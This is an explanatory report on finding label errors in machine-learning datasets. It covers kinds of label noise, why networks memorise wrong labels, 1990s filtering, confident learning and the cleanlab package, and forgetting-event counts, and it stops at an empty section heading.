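# Finding label errors by comparing a model's predictions with its training labels

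## What is a label error, and why would a trained model disagree with one?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the object in them or film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". People supply many of these labels and automatic procedures supply the rest, and both make mistakes. Rechecking every label can cost as much as the original labelling. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore trained models on a dataset, compared their predictions with the recorded labels, and set aside the examples on which the two differ. The same comparison is possible for the human judgements that developers use to train language models. There, a label records which of two answers a person preferred, and it is less clear what a wrong label would be.

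The *given label* is the label the dataset records for an example, right or wrong. The *true label* is the one the example would get if the task's written criteria were applied correctly. A *label error* is an example whose given label differs from its true label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a picture of a frog with the given label "cat" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The blog post *Working with Label Errors in NLP* lists a film review from the IMDB dataset that ends with "Definitely would recommend" but has the given label "negative".

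Some doubtful labels are not errors in this sense. MIT's lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning* sorts suspicious labels in the ImageNet photograph collection into label errors, pictures that show objects from several classes, and classes that overlap, as when a bathtub is labeled "tub". In the last two groups, the problem is the list of classes or the rule of one label per picture, and a different label would not be clearly better.

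Label errors can come from subjective judgement, data-entry mistakes, or labellers who lack the information they need, such as a doctor who cannot order the test that would settle a diagnosis (Brodley and Friedl, 1999, *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*). The cause largely determines whether the errors form a pattern.

### Kinds of label noise

Statisticians call wrong labels *noise* and classify it by what the chance of an error depends on. Under *uniform noise*, every label has the same probability δ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With K classes, each wrong class therefore has probability δ/(K − 1). For example, with ten classes and δ at 40%, 60% of the bird pictures keep the label "bird" and about 4.4% go to each of the other nine classes. Experimenters like uniform noise because they can add it to a clean dataset and know exactly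 which labels are wrong. It also makes errors easier to detect, because the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes and no single wrong label becomes common.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A table with one probability for each combination of true class and given label describes the noise completely. Northcutt and colleagues adopt this assumption and defend it by noting that a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". The assumption is a simplification because it gives every tiger photograph the same chance of being mislabeled, whether it is a sharp close-up or a blurry shot through a fence.

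Real annotators make more mistakes on blurry images. *Noise that depends on the example* accounts for this by letting the probability of an error vary with the input as well as the class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast drops, a dog's fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could be a black cat. Under heavy pixel noise, a bird looks like a frog among plants. Two well-known training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not at similar error rates when the noise came from unreliable labellers. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to handle.

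A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction on similar examples, so a model can learn it as a rule. Brodley and Friedl encountered this in land-cover maps, where mapmakers without better information recorded the vegetation that a region's soil and climate would naturally produce rather than the vegetation actually there. Such labels can consistently mark farmland as forest across a whole region.

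### What the model's output contains

For each example, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Suppose a picture of a bird has the given label "dog", and a three-class network gives it the logits 3 for "bird", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

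Two numbers measure how far this output departs from the given label. *Self-confidence* is the probability of the given label, here 0.11. The *margin* is the logit of the given label minus the largest logit among the other classes, here 1 − 3 = −2. A negative margin means the model predicts another class. Some researchers, including Northcutt and colleagues, calculate the same difference using probabilities and call it the normalised margin, which is −0.73 in this example.

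### Why the network first resists a wrong label and then fits it

Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each of which makes the given labels a little more probable. The gradient of cross-entropy, the standard loss function, pushes each logit in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for the given class, 0 for the others) and the predicted probability. For the bird labelled "dog", it pushes the "dog" logit up with a strength of 0.89 and the "bird" logit down with a strength of 0.84.

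The network uses the same weights for every picture, so a training step that raises the "bird" logit for one correctly labelled sparrow also raises it for other pictures with wings and a beak, including the one labelled "dog". *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes memorisation as the outcome of the tension between these updates and those from the picture's own wrong label. Its plots show the "bird" logit of such pictures well above the "dog" logit for most of training.

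The balance shifts later because correctly labelled pictures push less as the network learns to fit them. Suppose the network makes the same prediction for 100 similar bird pictures, 99 labelled "bird" and one labelled "dog". When it gives "bird" a probability of 0.5, each correctly labelled picture pushes the "bird" logit up with a strength of 0.5 and the mislabelled one pushes it down with the same strength, so the totals are 49.5 up and 0.5 down. When the probability reaches 0.99, each correctly labelled picture pushes with a strength of only 0.01, so the total upward push is 0.99, equal to the downward push from the mislabelled picture. From about this point, the network can reduce its loss most by using details that distinguish the mislabelled picture, such as a branch in the background or an odd crop. Weights that respond to these details can raise the probability of "dog" for this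 picture while barely affecting the other birds. Fitting an example's given label individually, without support from similar examples, is called *memorisation*.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same sequence occurs in a far simpler model. They took two clusters of points, replaced a fraction of the labels with random ones, and trained a linear classifier. If the clusters are tight enough and the data have nearly as many dimensions as examples, the classifier first moves towards the correct boundary and becomes more accurate even on the mislabelled points. Meanwhile, the gradient terms from correctly labelled points shrink and those from mislabelled points grow, and in the limit the classifier fits every wrong label. It can do this because the many dimensions include directions, at right angles to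 the useful one, in which it can fit individual points. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures and later reproduced their wrong labels.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. A standard image network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on test data, about what guessing among ten classes yields. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the pattern that remained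 in the data and memorised the random labels. Why a perfect fit does so little harm on ordinary data is still a puzzle, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied what networks learn first. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass over the data. On real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests that the easy ones follow patterns common to many examples. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. When the researchers randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on separate validation data peaked before accuracy on the training set became high, then fell as the network began to fit the random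 labels. This evidence suggests that networks learn shared patterns before individual exceptions.

### Two ways to keep the signal

A network that has trained long enough agrees with every label in its training set, so comparing its final predictions with those labels reveals no errors. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reproduces a definition by Vitaly Feldman that suggests a way around this. Feldman defines memorisation as the probability that a model predicts an example's given label after training with that example, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. For the mislabelled bird, the first probability may be close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the second is the useful one for judging the label.

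One solution is to use only *out-of-sample predictions*, which come from a model that did not train on the example it is predicting. *Cross-validation* produces them for a whole dataset. In k-fold cross-validation, one divides the data into k parts, trains a model on all but one, uses it to predict the labels of the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. With 1,000 examples and k = 5, five models each train on 800 examples and predict the other 200, so every example gets exactly one out-of-sample prediction. The drawback is having to train five models, each on somewhat less data. The training labels also contain errors, which will make some of the predictions wrong.

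The alternative is to examine the model's predictions before it memorises the labels. One trains on the full dataset, records the logits or predictions for every example after each pass, and looks at the early records or an average over all of them. If an example is mislabelled, the model's predictions disagree with its label for many passes. This method needs no held-out data, but it depends on looking at the right stage of training.

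### The filters of the 1990s

Both approaches descend from work that Brodley and Friedl began with the satellite maps of land cover. They built on older ideas, including a 1972 rule that discarded every example whose label differed from the majority label among its three nearest neighbours. Brodley and Friedl's procedure cross-validates several different learning algorithms, and each resulting classifier *flags* a left-out example, or marks its label as suspect, if it predicts another class. A majority filter removes the examples that more than half of the classifiers flag, while a consensus filter removes only those that all of them flag. The final model then trains on the remaining examples.

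To test this, they added errors between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. With 14.2% of the land-cover training labels corrupted, a nearest-neighbour classifier's test accuracy was 76.5% without filtering, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter. With no added errors, filtering made almost no difference.

A filter can go wrong by flagging a correct label or by missing a wrong one. *Precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong labels that the filter flags. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and three classifiers each flag 10% of the correct labels and miss 20% of the wrong ones, independently of each other, Brodley and Friedl's formulas give the following expected results.

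| Filter | Correct labels flagged (of 950) | Wrong labels flagged (of 50) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 40 | 30% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 27 | 45 | 63% | 90% |
| Consensus of three | 1 | 26 | 96% | 51% |

The first row shows that when errors are rare, a list of suspect labels can easily consist mostly of correct ones. The other rows are optimistic, because classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult examples, and the more their mistakes overlap, the less voting changes the result. Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus voting when data are scarce and majority voting when they are plentiful. That advice assumes that the filter deletes what it flags. If a person reviews the flags instead, a false flag only takes some of the reviewer's time, so recall matters more.

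### The assumption behind every method

Every method that learns from the dataset's own labels needs most labels near an example to be right, where "near" means similar in the features the model uses. With many classes, it can be enough for the true label to be the most common one nearby. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the nine wrong ones, this holds even at an error rate of 80%, since 20% of the labels are still correct and each wrong class gets about 9%.

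For two classes, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a formal version known as Massart noise, in which the probability of an error may vary from point to point but must always stay below a fixed bound under one half. An average below one half is not enough, and neither is the usual condition for class-conditional noise, that the two error rates add up to less than one. If 60% of birds are labeled "dog" and 10% of dogs are labeled "bird", the rates add up to 0.7, but a model that picks the more common label for each animal will call every bird a dog.

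Diochnos also calculates how little corruption this takes when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. In the example, the learner must give every input in a group the same label, and it picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The adversary selects groups that make up about 10% of the data and flips just over half of the labels in each. Slightly more than 5% of all labels are then wrong, but the learner is wrong on the full 10%. Comparing its predictions with the labels in these groups would miss the flipped labels and flag the correct ones as errors.

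The assumption can also fail when a label is correct but the example is unusual. A dog of an uncommon breed may have few neighbours labelled "dog", so a model that has not trained on it may well predict something else. Brodley and Friedl call such examples exceptions and concede that their filter can wrongly flag them as errors. They also warn that cross-validation does not protect against systematic errors. If one mechanism labelled the whole dataset, the part left out contains the same errors as the rest, and high accuracy on it may only mean that the model has learned those errors.

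## How does confident learning count and find label errors?

The filters of the 1990s flag a label whenever a classifier predicts a different class, whether with a probability of 51% or 99%. This works badly when the classifier is consistently more confident about some classes than others, as neural networks tend to be. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposed a method that compares each probability with what is typical for its class. The method estimates how many examples of each true class have each wrong label before it flags any examples. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and the method is available in the Python package cleanlab.

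### The two inputs and the thresholds

Confident learning takes two inputs: the given labels and a table of out-of-sample predicted probabilities, with one row per example and one column per class. It doesn't require verified labels or access to the model's internals, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Northcutt and colleagues mostly used four-fold cross-validation to get the predictions. For WebVision, a collection of over a million web images labeled with the search terms that found them, they instead used a network trained only on other images. Finding the suspect labels then took three minutes on a laptop.

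The first step is to set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j, written t_j, is the average self-confidence of the examples with the given label j:

t_j = (sum of p_j(x) over all examples x labelled j) / (number of examples labelled j)

Here p_j(x) is the predicted probability that example x belongs to class j. The average includes the mislabelled examples, since nobody yet knows which ones they are. The following invented dataset has ten pictures and two classes, A and B.

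| Picture | Given label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Model's first choice | Class it counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.98 | 0.02 | A | A |
| 2 | A | 0.97 | 0.03 | A | A |
| 3 | A | 0.96 | 0.04 | A | A |
| 4 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | A | A |
| 5 | A | 0.64 | 0.36 | A | none |
| 6 | B | 0.10 | 0.90 | B | B |
| 7 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 | B | B |
| 8 | B | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | B |
| 9 | B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | none |
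| 10 | B | 0.95 | 0.05 | A | A |

The self-confidences of the five pictures labelled A average 0.90, and those of the five labelled B average 0.55. These are the two thresholds.

### The confident joint

The *confident joint* is a table of counts with a row for each given label and a column for each estimated true label. An example labelled i adds one to the cell in row i and column j if its predicted probability for class j is at least the threshold t_j. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts only for the most probable of them. If it reaches none, it does not count. The diagonal cells count examples whose given label matches the estimated true label, and all other cells count suspected errors.

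Picture 9 is labelled B, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A filter based on simple disagreement flags it because the model gives A the higher probability. Confident learning doesn't count it in any cell, because its 0.6 is far below the 0.90 that pictures labelled A usually get and its 0.4 is below the threshold for B. Picture 10 reaches the threshold for A, so it goes into row B, column A, as a suspected error. The finished table has 4 and 0 in row A, and 1 and 3 in row B.

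A low threshold has the opposite effect. If the threshold for B were 0.45, a picture labelled A with probabilities of 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B would count as a B, even though the model's first choice is A. Thresholds fall when a dataset has several classes that the model cannot easily tell apart, and confident learning can then flag more labels than simple disagreement does.

Confident learning deliberately leaves some examples out. An image that belongs to none of the dataset's classes may get middling probabilities for several of them and reach no threshold, and Northcutt and colleagues argue that such images should not distort the counts. They also note that a stricter threshold, such as the 90th percentile of self-confidence, would find errors with higher confidence, but they chose the mean because they could prove results about it.

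The published formula and the software differ slightly on ties, where an example reaches more than one class's threshold. The formula assigns the example to the most probable class among those whose thresholds it reaches. The algorithm in the paper's appendix and the code printed in Cleanlab's *count* documentation page assign it to the most probable class of all. Suppose three classes have thresholds of 0.9, 0.25 and 0.2, and an example has probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. It reaches the second and third thresholds, so the formula assigns it to the second class. The code assigns it to the first, even though 0.45 is far below that class's threshold of 0.9. With two classes the rules always agree, because a tie means that the example has reached both thresholds.

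### From counts to proportions

The counts cover only the examples that reached a threshold, and some given labels may have lost more examples than others. Confident learning therefore rescales each row so that its total equals the number of examples with that given label. It then divides every cell by the size of the dataset:

Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] / total of row i) × (number of examples labelled i) / (number of examples)

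C is the confident joint, and Q is the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels. In the ten-picture dataset, the counts in row A increase from 4 and 0 to 5 and 0, and those in row B from 1 and 3 to 1.25 and 3.75. Dividing by ten gives 0.5, 0, 0.125 and 0.375, so the method estimates that 12.5% of the labels are wrong.

This step assumes that, for each given label, the omitted examples have the same mix of true classes as the counted ones. That is doubtful, because the omitted examples are those with low-confidence predictions, and people may also have found them hard to label.

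Northcutt and colleagues illustrate the method with a dataset of dogs, foxes and cows. The table below shows their counts, with proportions in brackets. This report adds the totals.

| Given label | Estimated true label: dog | Estimated true label: fox | Estimated true label: cow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 (0.25) | 40 (0.10) | 20 (0.05) | 160 (0.40) |
| fox | 56 (0.14) | 60 (0.15) | 0 (0.00) | 116 (0.29) |
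| cow | 32 (0.08) | 12 (0.03) | 80 (0.20) | 124 (0.31) |
| Total | 188 (0.47) | 112 (0.28) | 100 (0.25) | 400 (1.00) |

The diagonal holds 240 of the 400 pictures, so the method estimates that 40% of the labels are wrong. Each row shows how far to trust a label. Of the 116 pictures labelled "fox", 56 (48%) are probably dogs. Each column shows how pictures of one class were labelled. Of the 188 probable dogs, 30% are labelled "fox" and 17% "cow". The column totals estimate the true class sizes. By this estimate, dogs make up 47% of the pictures, although only 40% are labelled "dog".

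Each proportion here is the count divided by 400, which is correct if every picture reached a threshold. Suppose instead that the dataset has another 100 pictures labelled "dog" that reached no threshold. The rescaling then multiplies the counts in the first row by 260/160 and divides all the counts by 500. Foxes labelled "dog" rise from 0.10 to 0.13 of the dataset, and dogs labelled "fox" fall from 0.14 to about 0.11.

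### Choosing which labels to flag

The simplest rule is to flag every example that the confident joint places off the diagonal. Northcutt and colleagues use this rule by default because their main theorem covers it. Their other rules use the estimated joint distribution only to estimate the number of errors, then rank the examples to choose which ones to flag.

*Pruning by class* adds up the estimated errors for each given label and flags that many examples, starting with the lowest self-confidence. In the table above, it flags the 60 pictures labelled "dog" that have the lowest probability of being dogs, and likewise 56 labelled "fox" and 44 labelled "cow".

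*Pruning by noise rate* handles each cell separately. For the cell with 40 foxes labelled "dog", it ranks the 160 pictures labelled "dog" by the probability of "fox" minus that of "dog" and flags the top 40. For the cell with 20 cows labelled "dog", it ranks the same pictures by the probability of "cow" minus that of "dog" and flags the top 20. One picture can appear on both lists, so this rule may flag slightly fewer than 60 pictures in the row. A stricter variant flags only the examples that both pruning rules select.

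The ranking rules can flag examples that reached no threshold. If the dataset had ten copies of each of the ten pictures, the estimate for B would be 12.5 errors. Pruning by class would flag the ten copies of picture 10 and then two or three copies of picture 9, which the confident joint had left out.

A reviewer can sort the flags by normalised margin and start with the most negative. Deleting the flagged examples changes the balance of the classes, so Northcutt and colleagues weight the remaining examples during training. Each class's weight is the estimated share of that true class divided by its cell on the diagonal. This is 0.47/0.25, or 1.88, for dogs and 0.25/0.20, or 1.25, for cows. Dogs need more weight because a larger share of them had wrong labels and were deleted.

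### What the theorems guarantee

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the confident joint puts every example in the right cell. All their results assume class-conditional noise. They begin with an ideal model, whose probability for each label equals the fraction of examples in the true class that have that label. If 40% of bird pictures have the label "bird" and 60% have the label "dog", this model outputs 0.4 and 0.6 for every bird picture.

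Theorem 1 covers this ideal model and adds two requirements. Members of each class must receive that class's label more often than any other. Each label must also go to members of its own class at a higher rate than to members of any other class. If both hold, the confident joint finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones, and the estimated joint distribution is correct up to rounding. Northcutt and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since simple disagreement also succeeds under these conditions.

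The thresholds become useful when the first requirement fails. Take 100 birds and 100 dogs, where 60 of the birds have the label "dog" and 10 of the dogs have the label "bird". The ideal model gives "dog" the higher probability for every picture, so simple disagreement catches the 10 mislabelled dogs, misses the 60 mislabelled birds and wrongly flags the 40 birds with correct labels. Confident learning gets all 200 right:

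- The 50 pictures labelled "bird" are 40 birds, each with a "bird" probability of 0.4, and 10 dogs, each with 0.1. The threshold for "bird" is their average, 0.34.
- The 150 pictures labelled "dog" are 60 birds, each with a "dog" probability of 0.6, and 90 dogs, each with 0.9. The threshold for "dog" is 0.78.
- Every bird therefore reaches the "bird" threshold (0.4 against 0.34) and misses the "dog" threshold (0.6 against 0.78). Every dog reaches only the "dog" threshold.

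Here the method identifies the birds even though most of their labels are wrong. This relies on the assumption of class-conditional noise, under which all birds share the same error rates and so can be distinguished as a group. The second requirement is still necessary because if birds received the label "dog" more often than dogs did, the thresholds could not separate them.

Real models do not output ideal probabilities, so the remaining results drop that requirement, but they assume that no example reaches more than one threshold. One of them covers a model that is overconfident about a whole class. If the model adds 0.1 to every "dog" probability, the threshold, which is the average for pictures labelled "dog", also rises by 0.1, and the same pictures reach it.

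Theorem 2 allows a different error for every example and class, provided that no error moves a probability across its threshold. In an example from MIT's lecture slides *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the model can underestimate the probability by up to 0.3 and still count the example correctly. With a threshold of 0.8, it could underestimate by only 0.1. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since an example lands in the wrong cell exactly when an error moves its probability across a threshold. The theorem still shows that the exact probabilities do not matter as long as they fall on the right side of their thresholds. The proof also requires a very large dataset, in which the errors average out in the same way for every given label.

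Real data break several of these conditions. The noise usually depends on the example as well as the class, a model's errors on unusual examples have no guaranteed bound, and some pictures have no single true class. ImageNet even contains the same class twice, under the name "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. A picture can't show which of the two labels is right, so neither label is given to its own class at a clearly higher rate than to the other. Carefully made datasets otherwise meet the requirement about rates easily, because most of their labels are right. The guarantee of exact results therefore does not apply to real data, and how well the method works there has to be tested by experiment.

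### Experiments with errors added to CIFAR-10

For the main test, published in 2021, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20%, 40% or 70% of the training labels in CIFAR-10. They drew the error rates for each pair of classes at random and also varied the *sparsity*, the share of possible confusions that never occur. At a sparsity of 0, every class is sometimes mistaken for every other. At 0.6, the errors are concentrated in the remaining 40% of possible confusions. This is more realistic because people labeling ImageNet, for example, often label a missile "projectile" but hardly ever "wool".

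They then used four-fold cross-validation to flag labels, deleted the flagged examples, trained a 50-layer image network on the rest and measured its accuracy on the unaltered test set. They repeated this ten times for each variant of their method. They compared the variants with seven other ways of training on noisy labels, including INCV, which cleans the data over several rounds of cross-validation, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. These are the test accuracies in percent at a sparsity of 0.

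| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all labels (baseline) | 78.4 | 60.2 | 27.0 |
| Delete simple disagreements | 89.6 | 83.9 | 31.5 |
| Delete errors in the confident joint | 91.1 | 86.7 | 32.4 |
| Prune by class | 90.5 | 84.8 | 33.7 |
| Prune by noise rate | 90.7 | 87.1 | 41.0 |
| Delete only what both pruning rules select | 90.8 | 87.1 | 41.1 |
| INCV | 87.8 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
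| Mixup | 85.6 | 76.1 | 32.2 |

At 40% noise, the confident joint raised accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. Most of this gain does not depend on the thresholds, since deleting every example where the model's prediction differed from the label brought accuracy to 83.9%, 2.8 points below the confident joint. The confident joint's advantage over other methods grew as the errors became more concentrated. When sparsity rose from 0 to 0.6 at the same noise level, Mixup fell from 76.1% to 59.8% and INCV from 84.4% to 73.6%, while the confident joint stayed at about 87%.

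Since Northcutt and colleagues had added the errors themselves, they could also measure precision and recall. At 20% noise and a sparsity of 0, simple disagreement had a precision of 56% and a recall of 98%, compared with 67% and 86% for the confident joint. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 10,000 labels were wrong. Simple disagreement deleted about 7,700 correctly labelled pictures and left 200 wrong labels in place, while the confident joint deleted about 4,200 correct ones and left 1,400 wrong. The network trained after cleaning with the confident joint was more accurate, which suggests that keeping the 3,500 extra correct pictures helped more than removing another 1,200 errors. Someone who reviews the flagged pictures instead of deleting them might prefer simple disagreement's longer list, since it misses fewer errors.

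At 40% noise the two methods were closer. Simple disagreement had 74% precision and 97% recall, and the confident joint had 78% precision and 91% recall. Pruning by noise rate had higher precision than either, at 82%, but lower recall, at 88%. These figures compare only variants of one method. Other researchers later tested it against different detectors.

At 70% noise all the methods did badly. The confident joint reached 32.4%, only 5.4 points above the baseline, and a rival method that changes the loss function did slightly better with 33.0%. The typical error per cell in the estimates of the joint distribution rose from about 0.004 at the lower noise levels to between 0.010 and 0.017, almost the same as for estimates based on simple disagreement. A likely reason is that only three labels in ten are right, so in some classes a wrong label can be as common as the correct one. The network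 that supplies the predictions also learns little from such data.

The errors added in these experiments depended only on the true class, as the method assumes. The results show that the method works when this main assumption holds, but not how well it works on errors that people make on difficult pictures.

Confident learning was also faster than INCV, its closest competitor, which took between 6 and 20 hours on the same machine. Confident learning took less than three hours in total: an hour for cross-validation, under a minute to find the errors and an hour to retrain the model.

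### What it found in real datasets

In the ImageNet training set, the largest cells off the diagonal mostly revealed problems with the list of classes. The largest held 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method classified as "missile", and another held 433 with the reverse. Simple disagreement found 494 and 362 such images, respectively. Other large cells paired "breastplate" with "cuirass" and "corn" with "ear". The duplicate class "maillot" was also among the top ten. The maintainers would have to merge these classes or define them better, and they can use the confident joint to find them.

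Nobody knew the true labels here, so Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 flags from pruning by noise rate. Of these, 58% were either label errors, images with several objects, or problems with the classes, so the share of actual label errors must have been lower. The other 42% were false alarms. Northcutt and two other co-authors later audited ten widely used test sets with the method, followed by a larger human check.

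Northcutt and colleagues then deleted flagged images in stages, and at each stage they trained an 18-layer network five times on the remaining images. Accuracy on ImageNet's validation set was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than when they deleted the same number of images at random. The difference was 2.0 to 3.3 points for the 20 classes with the noisiest labels, and 4.5 to 16.8 points for the duplicated "maillot" class. They could delete about 10% of the training set and still get slightly higher accuracy than with all of it. Errors in the validation labels, which they did not correct, may hide part of the benefit.

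The method also works with much simpler models. Northcutt and colleagues applied it to about ten million Amazon reviews, using logistic regression to predict whether a review came with one, three or five stars. Most of the top flags looked reasonable, such as glowing reviews with a low rating. The exceptions were sarcastic reviews like "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The classifier averages over short sequences of words and doesn't detect the sarcasm, so it predicts a different rating from the one given, even though the given rating is probably right.

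One test of the effect on training used a million reviews, about a quarter of which confident learning methods had flagged. A classifier trained on all the reviews had a test accuracy of 86.3% after 20 passes over the data, but this fell to 84.4% after 50. With the suspected errors removed, accuracy after 50 passes was 90.1% and still rising. The test's design favours confident learning, because the same methods that removed the reviews had first selected them for inclusion.

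### The cleanlab package

The package grew out of Rank Pruning, an earlier method for two classes that Northcutt and Chuang published with Tailin Wu in 2017. Northcutt and two colleagues founded a company around the package in 2021. Handshake, a career network that also supplies AI developers with human-made training data, bought the company in January 2026, according to Northcutt's *Letter from the CEO* (2026). The package remains open source and is moving to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Under the previous licence, companies had to publish the code they built on the package or pay for a commercial licence.

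The current software differs from the paper in ways that affect the results. It prunes by noise rate by default, although Cleanlab's source code includes a note about possibly switching to the confident joint. It also withdraws a flag if the model's first choice is the given label. This prevents some false alarms caused by low thresholds, but it loses part of what the theorems guarantee. In the example with 100 birds and 100 dogs, the model's first choice for the 60 mislabelled birds is "dog", their given label, so the package would flag them and then withdraw the flags.

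Cleanlab's counting code enters at least one correct example for every class in the confident joint, even if no example reached the threshold, which matters for small datasets. The documentation recommends the rescaled estimate when there are fewer than four classes, because the raw counts may then be too low.

The package now covers many kinds of data beyond the paper's setting of one label per example. When an example can have several labels, such as a photograph tagged both "beach" and "dog", it builds a separate two-by-two table for each class. Each table compares whether examples were given that label with whether they should have been. Cleanlab also lists tools for labels on single words, such as the names of people and places in a text, and for numerical values, outlined objects and individual pixels in images. When several people have labelled the same examples, a method called CROWDLAB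 trains a classifier and uses it to help estimate a consensus label and the quality of each label. A related tool, ActiveLab, suggests which examples to label next and which to have labelled again.

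## What do forgetting events and the area under the margin reveal during training?

Confident learning usually requires training several models. An alternative that takes less computation is to train one model on the whole dataset and record its output for every example after each *epoch*, or pass over the data. Researchers call this record the *training dynamics*.

Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from birds over four epochs. Its training set includes the three pictures below, all labelled "dog". The table gives each picture's margin after each epoch.

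| Picture | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an ordinary dog | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| B: a bird labelled "dog" | −3 | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| C: a dog of an uncommon breed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

All three margins are positive after the fourth epoch, so the network now predicts "dog" for every picture, including the bird. The error can be seen only in its earlier predictions. The methods differ in how they turn a picture's record across epochs into a score.

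### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network starts to misclassify an example it had classified correctly. Let acc(i, t) be 1 if the network's prediction for example i after training step t matches the given label, and 0 otherwise. A *forgetting event* occurs when acc(i, t) = 1 and acc(i, t + 1) = 0. The opposite change is a *learning event*. The sequence wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right contains two forgetting events and three learning events.

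Checking every example after every step would take too long, so Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a training batch. Their count of forgetting events is therefore a lower bound, since the network may forget and relearn an example between two checks.

An example is *unforgettable* if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterwards. Examples that the network never learns also have no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues rank them as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. Otherwise, a mislabeled example whose given label the network never learned to predict would rank among the easiest examples.

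In five training runs with different random starting points, 91.7% of the training examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were unforgettable in every run. In CIFAR-10 the share was 31.3%. The average correlation between forgetting counts from different runs was 0.89. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the gradients to make the updates random, the network forgot each example at most twice. The counts therefore seem to reflect properties of the examples more than chance.

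"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random to test how wrong labels affect forgetting. The most forgotten examples were mislabelled, and no mislabelled example was learned and then never misclassified again. The same images had far fewer forgetting events when they kept their original labels.

A high forgetting count is still weak evidence of a label error, because difficult pictures with correct labels also get one. In another test, Toneva and colleagues added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the pictures without changing any labels. The forgetting counts of these pictures looked much like those of mislabelled ones. This is probably because training on other pictures does little to help the network learn either kind of example. The network learns them mainly when it trains on them directly, and updates from other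 pictures can then undo the change. This can happen both to a bird labelled "dog" and to a correctly labelled dog that looks like few other dogs.

Such difficult examples can be valuable. Toneva and colleagues removed training examples, starting with those the network forgot least, and trained new networks on the rest. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 or 80% of MNIST without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Removing CIFAR-10 pictures at random reduced accuracy much sooner. They also removed blocks of 5,000 examples from different parts of the ranking, and accuracy usually fell more when the block had more forgetting events. The loss became smaller again only for the most forgotten examples, which suggests that some of them were harmful, perhaps because their labels were wrong. Deleting examples with high forgetting counts would therefore remove many useful ones along with the errors.

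Forgetting counts can also miss wrong labels. The predictions for picture B are wrong in the first three epochs and right in the fourth, so it has no forgetting events and counts as unforgettable. Picture C, which has a correct label, has one forgetting event. If training had stopped after the third epoch, the network would never have learned picture B, which would have ranked as the most suspicious of the three.

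Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, suspect that this happens often, because networks may learn mislabelled examples so late that they have little time to forget them. They measured detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. A random score has an AUC of 0.5. With 10% of the labels wrong, forgetting counts had an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 (worse than guessing) on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained their networks until the networks fitted the training labels, so the rule about never-learned examples could hardly help.

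### Data maps and the hard-to-learn region

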